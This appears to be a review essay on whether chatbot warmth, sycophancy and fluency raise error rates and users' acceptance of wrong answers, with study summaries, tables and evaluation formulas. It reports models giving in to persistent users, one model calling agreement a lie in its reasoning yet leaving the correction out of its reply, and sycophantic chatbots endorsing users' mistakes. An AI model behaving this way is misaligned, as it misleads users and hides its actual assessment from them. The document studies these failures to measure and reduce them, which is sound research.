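All five models date from 2024, and the main result covers only fine-tuning on examples, whereas commercial developers also use reinforcement learning. The study also tested only one way of making models warmer, which included training them to use validating language, and that is already close to agreement. A model trained to be friendly and blunt might lose no accuracy. Ibrahim told PsyPost that she did not think the lesson was "warmth is bad".

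### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the Oxford study lacked the most direct control, a version trained on the same conversations without rewriting. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on both the original and the warm responses. They also made a warm dataset of 4,803 examples from material similar to the tests.

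Their tests included TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three of the four that the Oxford study used. Averaging their results on these three gives the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Same conversations, tone unchanged | Same conversations, made warm | Test-like material, made warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
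| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

Training on the conversations lowered test scores by about 6 points, whether or not the conversations had been made warmer. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to *distribution shift*: the conversations are long and varied, while the tests consist of single factual questions, so the training moves the model away from what the tests measure.

This objection is strong for small models but weaker for large ones. The same kind of training did almost no harm to the Oxford cold versions, which were all larger models trained on far fewer conversations. Llama-8b, the model closest to those in the new study, was the one that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment. Both results could be explained if heavy retraining damages small models whatever the tone, while warmth does additional damage to some larger ones. Training Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the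 Oxford conversations without rewriting them would test this directly.

Shi and colleagues' own experiments with prompts give some support to the Oxford side. A warm system prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%, and its mathematics score fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer. They did not retrain the model, so distribution shift from training cannot explain the losses. Part of the TriviaQA drop may come from the scoring, which required the answer to match the key and may have penalised chatty replies. The warm prompt also halved Llama-3.1-8B's score in medical reasoning, but it raised that model's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a longer prompt led it to work through the steps.

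This dispute matters most to a developer deciding whether to change a chatbot's tone. It matters less to someone assessing a finished chatbot, who can measure the error rate directly. If retraining caused the extra errors and the warm tone makes users accept them, the finished chatbot still has both problems, and an error rate measured before retraining will be too low.

### Making a model warm without losing accuracy

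The last column of the table suggests that warmth need not reduce factual accuracy much. But Shi and colleagues drew the test-like material from the training portions of established datasets, several of which also supplied the tests. Training on such similar material could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The experiment didn't include a version trained on the same material in a neutral tone, which would have shown whether it did.

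The same training also made the models less honest on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Honesty fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. A version that varied its tone by subject was direct in mathematics, firm with users who sought agreement, professional in medicine and warm only in emotional support. Its honesty fell by only 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and rose by 20 in Qwen. However, MASK has only 125 questions here, and in the larger dataset the warm versions were more honest than the versions with unchanged tone, so it is too early to conclude that warmth generally makes models less honest.

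Prompts can limit warmth in a similar way. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, its mathematics score stayed within about a point of the original, and it had its best result on TriviaQA.

Some of the extra errors may come from information that models add when they try to sound kind. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had several models edit doctors' messages to patients to make them more empathetic. The models treated short messages as incomplete and added information. With most models, the share of facts in the edited message that were supported was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for short messages than for long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added information, but its share stayed between 90% and 95% at every length, which suggests that the problem is avoidable. The study also suggests a weakness in the Oxford method, since GPT-4o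 may have introduced errors while rewriting the training conversations. The Oxford researchers compared a random 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

Warmth may be harder to separate from sycophancy than from factual error. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering against sycophancy also made the model less warm, even when the researchers steered towards warmth at the same time and removed the part of the warmth pattern that it shared with sycophancy.

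When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, however, it said that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The changes were small, such as adding "Good question", and the announcement gave no figures. A steady sycophancy score also doesn't show that factual accuracy held up. A developer could show whether a change of tone affects its own product's accuracy by publishing error rates on the same questions before and after the change.

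### Sycophancy

Sycophancy by definition involves a loss of accuracy or judgement, so a useful test measures how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one. All current models seem somewhat sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested models up to the leading chat products of September 2026, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But favouring one side of a decision is not necessarily an error, so evaluators usually measure sycophancy on questions with known answers. They ask a question, push back on the model's answer, and ask again. The share of answers that change is the *flip rate*.

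A flip rate alone does not reveal whether the model got worse. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and each changes 24 answers when the user objects. One abandons 22 right answers and corrects 2 wrong ones, so it ends with 50 errors. The other abandons 2 and corrects 22, and ends with 10. To find the effect on the error rate, an evaluator has to count changes in each direction:

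error rate afterwards = e + s × [(1 − e) × r − e × w]

Here e is the error rate before any objection, s is the share of conversations in which the user objects, r is the share of right answers the model abandons after an objection, and w is the share of wrong answers it corrects after one. If e is 10%, s is 20%, r is 30% and w is 50%, the final error rate is 14.4%. The formula assumes that users object to right and wrong answers equally often.

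Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that real models differ in this way. They replayed conversations with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and compared each reply with one from the same conversation without the user's objection. Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions, which have known answers.

When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 points, often because it worked through the problem in its reply. Only 15% of its replies contained visible working without an objection, compared with 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. The great majority of the replies with working under those objections ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually did so without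 showing any new calculation. Pressure therefore made Sonnet more accurate and Haiku less accurate, though both would count as sycophantic on a simple flip rate.

How often a model changes its verdict also depends on how the user objects. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly challenged the answer without offering another. The models' rankings under these two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. Huang and Zhang also found that the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers varied between attempts than on questions where it always gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5 showed no effect on either kind of question. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which many users have switched on, so these figures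 may not apply to everyday use.

Models do worse in longer arguments. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never gave way and made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. In one part of the test, each of the 100 questions rested on a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The model under test failed if it asserted the false claim as its own view. Excluding cases where the model was wrong from the start gives the rates at which models abandoned an initially correct position.

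| Model | Right at first | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 of 100 | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 of 100 | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 of 100 | 46% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 of 100 | 48% | 97% |

Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they found the correct position still present in 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed in which the model gave in. In one case, DeepSeek identified agreement as a lie in its reasoning and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with a weakening of the model's position, which fits the Oxford finding about sadness.

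The results show that a test with one objection will miss many of the errors that a persistent user can cause. But the rates in the table don't estimate how often models mislead ordinary users, few of whom will argue a point 25 times. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, including its own, and agreed with a human checker on 86% of a sample from this part of the test.

Figures from actual use are lower. Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied personal guidance in a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. It found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*. The company attributed this partly to training Claude to be empathetic. These percentages are not error rates, because advice about relationships seldom has a known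 correct answer.

Training can reduce sycophancy. After Anthropic added training examples about relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often in that area as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas as well. Correcting sycophancy partway through a conversation is harder. When Anthropic had its models take over older conversations in December 2025, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic interpreted these results as a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy.

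Reducing sycophancy does not automatically reduce errors, because it can also make a model agree too rarely. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with both sides of an issue and steered them against sycophancy. Agreement with true factual statements fell by 20%. Agreement with plainly false ones was already close to zero, so the steering only made the models less accurate on plain facts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) had better results with Gemma-3, a Google model. Steering against sycophancy made it much less likely to abandon right answers under pressure from a user, with little effect on its accuracy. Steering it towards truthfulness improved its answers but did not stop it from changing them when a user objected. At least in that model, answering correctly and keeping a correct answer seem to be largely separate abilities, so an ordinary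 accuracy test does not reliably predict what happens after an objection.

### Fluency

Fluency is harder to test because researchers rarely vary it alone. The best-known argument linking it to error concerns confident guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 76 and makes 24 errors on average. If it admits ignorance, it scores 70 and makes none. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will therefore pick the one that makes more errors.

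Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. One way is to deduct points for wrong answers. With a one-point deduction, guessing raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. With a three-point deduction, that chance must be above 75%.

They also argue that some errors arise earlier, during the initial training on large amounts of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. They expect a model that has had only this training to make up answers to at least 20% of birthday questions if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

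This explains why a model might guess when it should admit ignorance, and a confidently worded guess also removes a warning sign for the user. But the paper does not compare fluent answers with hesitant ones. A model could say fluently that it does not know, and training it to do so would reduce errors without making it less fluent.

Studies of answer length offer more data, but their results conflict, and length is a rough substitute for fluency. The Oxford study found longer answers slightly more accurate. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote more tended to do better, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The correlation probably reflects ability, since GPT-5.5 came second with one of the shortest answers, about 990 words, and much of the extra length in other models' answers was headings and background that the question did not require.

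Other studies found the opposite. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested descriptions of chest X-rays, answers containing a hallucination, or invented finding, were longer in every model. Given one answer with a hallucination and one without, choosing the longer would identify the faulty one 78% of the time. For short, specific questions this fell to 45%, slightly worse than chance. A longer description contains more statements that could be false. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found that failed answers to chemistry problems were also longer, and suggests that models write more when a problem is difficult for them. If so, difficulty causes both the length and the error, and shortening the answer would not correct it.

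The relation between a trait and accuracy can change direction. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) sorted each model's answers to questions about images into five groups by length. When the model received all the evidence at once, accuracy rose from 55.8% in the shortest group to 58.9% in the middle one, then fell to 40.8% in the longest. When the evidence arrived over several turns, accuracy fell from the shortest group onwards. The extra length seems to include both useful reasoning and hedging.

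Training may still favour unnecessary length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that chatbots add avoidable text even when answering simple factual questions. This fits earlier evidence that training on preferences can reward an answer for looking thorough even when the extra material does not make it more correct. But none of these studies kept the content fixed, varied only how smoothly a model learned to express it, and measured the model's errors. Researchers could use the Oxford method to do this. They would train one model on answers rewritten in polished prose and another on plain answers with the same facts and stated confidence, then compare how often the two models make errors.

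### Verdicts

| Trait | Does it make the model wrong more often? | What to use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Mixed. Warm versions often err more, but for small models retraining alone can explain the loss | The finished chatbot's own error rate, measured with sad and mistaken users included; failing that, an increase of 0 to 7 points on neutral questions and up to 12 with such users |
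| Sycophancy | Established for wrong beliefs and pushback, though some models correct themselves more than they give in | Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, counted separately and weighted by how often users object |
| Fluency | Untested as a matter of wording. The case that current scoring rewards guessing is strong, and the evidence on length is contradictory | No general adjustment; count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance |

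## Test whether the traits make users accept wrong answers

A trait raises the miss rate if people accept wrong answers more often when the answers have the trait. To test this, an experimenter needs two versions of the same wrong answer, such as one warm and one neutral, and a count of how many people accept each. She also needs both versions of some right answers, to tell whether the trait makes errors harder to notice or makes people more willing to accept any answer. Few experiments cover all four cases, and many measure something other than acceptance.

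### Trust, preference, persuasion and reliance

*Trust* is a belief about the model, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. *Preference* is a wish to use one model rather than another. *Persuasion* is a change in attitude after hearing the model's arguments. *Reliance*, or acceptance, is following the model's advice in a decision. Only reliance on wrong answers counts toward the joint failure rate, and the other three are poor substitutes because they may not change with it.

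*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured trust, persuasion and reliance in one experiment. The 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted with an AI assistant that argued, in a warm or a neutral tone, that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half the participants, the assistant also tailored its explanations to their job or hobbies.

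Without the tailoring, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one, by about 7 points of confidence in the experts. But tone did not detectably change people's trust or decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. A researcher who measured only persuasion would have concluded that warmth protects people from an assistant's influence. People who said they knew a lot about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it. The scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show how warmth affects whether people accept errors.

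*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference in trust without a similar difference in influence. In one of its three experiments, 801 people read advice about a personal conflict. Some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had, though the wording was the same. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the adviser less and rated its integrity about a point lower on a seven-point scale, but the advice influenced both groups' judgement of the conflict to a similar extent.

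People can trust a more reliable model less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers. With no special instructions, the model's final answers were correct on 59.6% of questions. With instructions to put accuracy above agreement, 81.9% were correct. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions. People rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. They changed their opinions about equally often with every version, in roughly 37% of discussions.

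That comparison took its accuracy scores and trust ratings from different tasks, so it does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner. Still, a developer who used trust ratings to choose between the two would have picked the version that gives in more easily.

Preference can increase harm indirectly, because someone who likes a chatbot will probably ask it more questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most people preferred a sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. If the joint failure rate stays the same, doubling the number of questions doubles the number of joint failures, even though the user is no worse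 at spotting errors.

### Warmth

The most direct test of warmth is the quiz by Yazan and colleagues described earlier, in which the chatbot answered three of the six questions wrongly. For example, when asked which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, it answered Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to continue.

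The results are in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Warmth raised the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.72 (p = .030), roughly doubling the odds. A particular person who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot 40% of the time would accept it from the warm one about 58% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no change in the odds to nearly four times the odds.

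Warmth raised the log-odds of agreement with right answers by 0.66 (p = .057), almost the same as for wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant, and they describe warmth as increasing agreement specifically when the chatbot is wrong. But the two p-values fell just either side of the usual .05 threshold. To show that warmth hides errors in particular, the researchers would need evidence that the two effects differ, and the gap of 0.06 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either effect. A better reading is that warmth makes people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot tells them, though even this is not firmly established, since the effect across all answers was 0.47 (p = .077).

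Whether the rise is general or specific to errors matters a lot to a developer. The next table starts from invented figures for a neutral chatbot, with people accepting 40% of its wrong answers and 70% of its right ones. It then changes the odds by the amounts the experiment estimated for a warm tone.

| Answers that are wrong | Tone | Wrong and accepted | Right and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Neutral | 4.0% | 63.0% |
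| 10% | Warm | 5.8% | 73.7% |
| 50% | Neutral | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| 50% | Warm | 28.9% | 40.9% |

If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the warm tone leads users to accept about 2 more wrong answers and about 11 more right answers per 100 answers. Many developers would consider that a good trade unless the errors were dangerous. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, as in the quiz, the tone leads users to accept more additional wrong answers than right ones. Joint failure rises by about 45% in both cases, so any estimate of it has to include the effect of tone, even where warmth helps users on balance. The table leaves out any accuracy the model loses by becoming warmer.

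Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people finally got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement with the chatbot could still rise because each question had four options, so a warm tone could move people from another wrong option to the chatbot's wrong answer without making them less accurate. Some of the extra joint failures therefore replace mistakes that people would have made anyway, and the increase in harm may be smaller than the increase in acceptance. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a loss of accuracy, since the estimate for questions that the chatbot got wrong was negative but very uncertain.

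Two other experiments, the flood-barrier experiment and one by Cheng and colleagues, found no effect of warmth on what people decided or concluded. Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly change how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Neither experiment used questions with correct answers, so the results do not directly contradict the quiz. But they make a large effect less likely, and the evidence that warmth raises acceptance comes mainly from one experiment with six questions.

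### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to test because it changes what the model tells people as well as how it tells them. A sycophantic version usually gives more wrong answers, so people can accept more wrong answers in total even if they accept the same share of them as before.

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who received approval felt 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to do something about the conflict, such as apologise. In letters to the other person, half of them apologised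 or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those whose chatbot had disapproved.

People also trusted the approving model more. In the two experiments that made this comparison, they rated its capability 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. These differences are small compared with the changes in judgement, which is another reason not to measure trust in place of acceptance.

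It is less clear that these people accepted a wrong answer, because advice about personal conflicts has no answer key. The Reddit verdicts are a reasonable substitute in the imagined dilemmas, but the researchers included no dilemmas in which the person was right, so they cannot compare the effects of false and deserved reassurance. They also had no neutral condition. They tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves, as well as from approval making them surer.

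In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) found that people trusted a sycophantic model less on questions with known answers. She asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had access to ordinary ChatGPT and half to a version instructed to agree with them. They gave a first answer to each question and then a final answer, with a chance to consult the chatbot in between. Consulting it was required for the first question and optional for the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 consulted and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

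This does not show that sycophancy lowers the miss rate, because the two groups saw different answers. The sycophantic version endorsed whatever people had guessed, so it was presumably wrong much more often than ordinary ChatGPT, and people had good reason to follow it less. To compare miss rates, Carro would have had to count only the wrong answers in each group.

It is also hard to define following when a chatbot agrees with the user. Carro counted people as following if they asked the chatbot the question and then gave its answer. That would include someone who distrusted the reply but kept her own matching guess for lack of anything better. Sixteen people used the sycophantic version throughout, followed it every time and never saw the correct answers, yet fifteen of them described its responses as unreliable and inaccurate. This may be because the usual definition counts them as accepting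 its answers even if the chatbot had no influence on what they chose.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four known flaws, and gave them a different chatbot for each program. One chatbot was sycophantic and endorsed the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the other corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. About 47% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot went into following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other.

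Yet the students relied on the two chatbots about equally overall, and they did not become more cautious when the sycophantic one gave more bad advice. So the experiment shows a large rise in joint failure but does not show a rise in the miss rate. Multiplying the higher error rate by an unchanged miss rate might have predicted the joint failure rate fairly well. But the students used bad advice about as readily as good advice, which is close to the unselective acceptance described earlier.

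*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related problem. When an AI chose information to suit people's existing hypotheses, they became more confident in those hypotheses without getting any closer to the truth. This can happen even when the information is true, so an evaluator who checks each statement for errors could miss it.

Sycophancy combines agreement with praise, and *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tried to separate the two. In the study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either adapted to their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed from 1 to 7.

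| | Presents both sides | Adapts to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also praised them and more authentic if it did not. Sun and Wang suggest that a second friendly signal makes people suspect a motive. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. But praise also made it seem more like a person, which was associated with greater trust. The study measured only ratings, on a topic with no correct answer (self-driving cars), and people's attitudes to the topic barely changed. If the pattern also holds for factual errors, though, a developer who removes the praise but leaves the agreement could make wrong answers more convincing.

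Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for evidence that flattery or validation makes critical information easier to accept, and found none.

Agreement is the part of sycophancy most likely to make users accept wrong answers specifically. A sycophantic model tends to make the mistakes that its user already believes, and the diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues showed that people seldom reconsider an answer that matches their own. Two models with the same error rate could therefore have very different miss rates if one makes errors at random and the other makes errors that match its user's beliefs. None of these experiments establishes that praise alone makes people accept more errors.

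### Fluency

The best evidence on fluency concerns the length of explanations. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This added confidence presumably extends to wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers measured belief in the answers, though, and people may not act on an answer they think is probably right.

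They also reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Uniformly confident wording seems to cause harm by hiding how confident the model is, and in that respect it specifically increases acceptance of wrong answers.

To lower the miss rate without leading people to reject right answers, a model has to express more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. In the background to their flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people trusted an AI search engine less, and agreed with its answers less often, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. A model that hedges every answer could produce the same result, but it would lead people to reject right answers along with wrong ones.

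Explanations can also make users less likely to notice a wrong answer when they check it. Yazan and colleagues summarise a study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people verified claims faster with ChatGPT than by reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. In a small study of medical questions by Mayerhofer and colleagues, several participants considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". These remarks suggest that people treat a good explanation as evidence that the answer is right, which is justified only if the model explains its right answers better than its wrong ones.

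The evidence supports a general effect of long explanations on confidence and a more specific effect of leaving out statements of uncertainty. It does not show that good writing alone makes people accept errors, because no experiment here varied how smooth the prose was while keeping length, content and stated confidence fixed.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they differed in how many participants noticed the sycophancy. Carro describes the chatbot's agreement in her experiment as highly exaggerated, and many of her participants recognised it as abnormal. In the programming study by Bo and colleagues, the sycophancy was subtler, and 17 of the 24 students did not recognise it in either chatbot. Some who saw a difference attributed it to how they had worded their questions. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, although they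 had accomplished almost nothing with one of them.

Noticing sycophancy does not always help users. One student told the researchers that an agreeable tone made him more sceptical, while others found it encouraging. In Carro's study, some participants followed the sycophantic version throughout without seeing the correct answers. Most of them knew something was wrong, but the study's rules did not allow them to look anything up.

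Access to the correct answer may matter more than suspicion. Carro showed the right answers to half of each group after every question. Among people who used the sycophantic version, trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = .0016) but not for those who did not (p = .26). The subgroups were small, so this is only weak evidence that they really differed. A difference is plausible, though, because people who learn that a chatbot misled them have a reason to trust it less. Most users of real chatbots get no such feedback.

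Being able to search the web was a weaker protection in the quiz. People who visited more ordinary websites were no less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. This is probably partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and used common misleading search results as the wrong options. Checking should help more when a quick search can settle the question, but it may help little when the web misleads both the model and the user.

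The supposedly neutral chatbots were also slightly warm. On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the neutral version's warmth at 4.78 in the quiz and 4.49 in the flood-barrier experiment, both above the midpoint of 4. The warm version in the quiz scored 5.66. Similarly, the ordinary model that Naveed and Fain tested already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. They found that making it more sycophantic did not raise trust, while making it less sycophantic lowered trust. If a trait's effect levels off, adding more of the trait will change little, even if the amount already present has a large effect. A fair test would include a version colder or less agreeable than the default.

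In the quiz, 82 of the 199 participants checked ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether someone checked depended almost entirely on the person rather than the question. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Most had a fixed habit, so a warm tone had little opportunity to change how often they checked.

Trust predicted who accepted wrong answers better than checking did. People whose general trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, about as large an effect as the warm tone had. They were also more likely to agree with right answers, so trust, too, seems to raise acceptance in general. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the quiz, so using the chatbot may have influenced the ratings.

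Experience with AI may offer some protection from sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after a chat than less frequent users did. Bo and colleagues found that sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots most. In the quiz, people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the flood-barrier experiment, however, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI followed the assistant more. They may have been overconfident or judged its arguments good enough to use. The experiment had no correct answer, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

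A miss rate from one group of people may therefore not hold for another. The quiz required participants to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited, and most people who opened the survey left at that point. Those who stayed may not have been typical in how much they trusted or checked a chatbot. Before applying a miss rate to a product, an evaluator should ask a sample of its users the same questions about trust and experience, then weight the experimental results to match their answers.

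## Measure both failures on the same answers

Suppose a warm tone makes a model err more often and also makes users accept more of its errors. The two effects could still occur mostly on different questions. For example, warmth might add errors mainly on everyday questions, where users catch most mistakes, and make users accept more errors mainly on obscure ones, where the model rarely errs.

| Questions | Error rate, neutral to warm | Miss rate, neutral to warm | Joint failure, neutral to warm |
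|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday (half) | 4% to 20% | 10% to 10% | 0.4% to 2.0% |
| Obscure (half) | 2% to 2% | 40% to 80% | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Average | 3% to 11% | 25% to 45% | 0.6% to 1.8% |

Someone who multiplied the averages would conclude that warmth raises joint failure more than sixfold, from 0.75% to 4.95%. In fact joint failure triples.

The evidence on warmth leaves this possibility open. The Oxford study measured errors in retrained models without any users. The quiz by Yazan and colleagues measured users' acceptance of answers to different questions, using GPT-4.1 instructed, but not retrained, to be warm. To show that warmth is a common cause, an evaluator has to find both effects in the same model, with the same questions and users.

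### The record to keep

The evaluator needs one row of data for every answer a user sees. Each row should record the question, the user, the trait setting (such as warm or neutral), whether the answer was correct, and whether the user accepted it. Without the question and the user, the evaluator can't tell whether a link between the failures comes from the trait, from hard questions, or from a few very trusting users.

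Knowing what the user thought beforehand also helps. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where a person's first decision disagreed with the AI, with separate counts for right and wrong advice. For datasets without a first decision, it estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. Both methods measure the AI's influence. Joint failure also includes wrong answers that the user already believed, so an evaluator should keep both counts.

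Sorting the rows by correctness and acceptance gives a table with four cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) classifies its results this way in an experiment where the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Its percentages for one way of presenting the advice give the following counts per 100 trials.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| AI right | 51 | 24 | 75 |
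| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The top left cell shows joint failures. The miss rate is 14 out of 25, or 56%. People who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to replace a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

When the advice was presented differently, people followed right advice more often (77% of the time instead of 68%) and also followed wrong advice more often (65% instead of 56%). Joint failure therefore rose from 14 to 16 per 100 trials, though the experiment did not detect a reliable difference in how often people followed wrong advice. Reporting only how often people followed the AI overall would have hidden both changes.

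### Phi and excess joint error

Two numbers summarise how far a pair of failures departs from independence. *Excess joint error* is the difference between the observed rate of both failures and the rate that the product rule predicts:

excess joint error = P(both) − P(first) × P(second)

*Phi* divides this difference by the spread of the two outcomes, which turns it into a correlation:

phi = excess joint error ÷ √[P(first) × (1 − P(first)) × P(second) × (1 − P(second))]

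The excess and phi are both zero when the failures are independent. In the table above, 25% of answers were wrong and 65% were accepted, so if the two were independent, about 16% of answers would be both wrong and accepted. The observed rate is 14%. The excess is therefore about −2 points and phi is about −0.1, which means people were slightly better than chance at rejecting wrong advice.

That tests for unselective acceptance. It can't show whether users are worst at spotting errors on the questions the model gets wrong, because the table doesn't include how they would have treated errors on the other questions. To find out, for each question an evaluator can show one user the model's own answer and another user a planted error, then match the results by question. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions.

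| | Planted error accepted | Planted error caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Model's own answer right | 260 | 540 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

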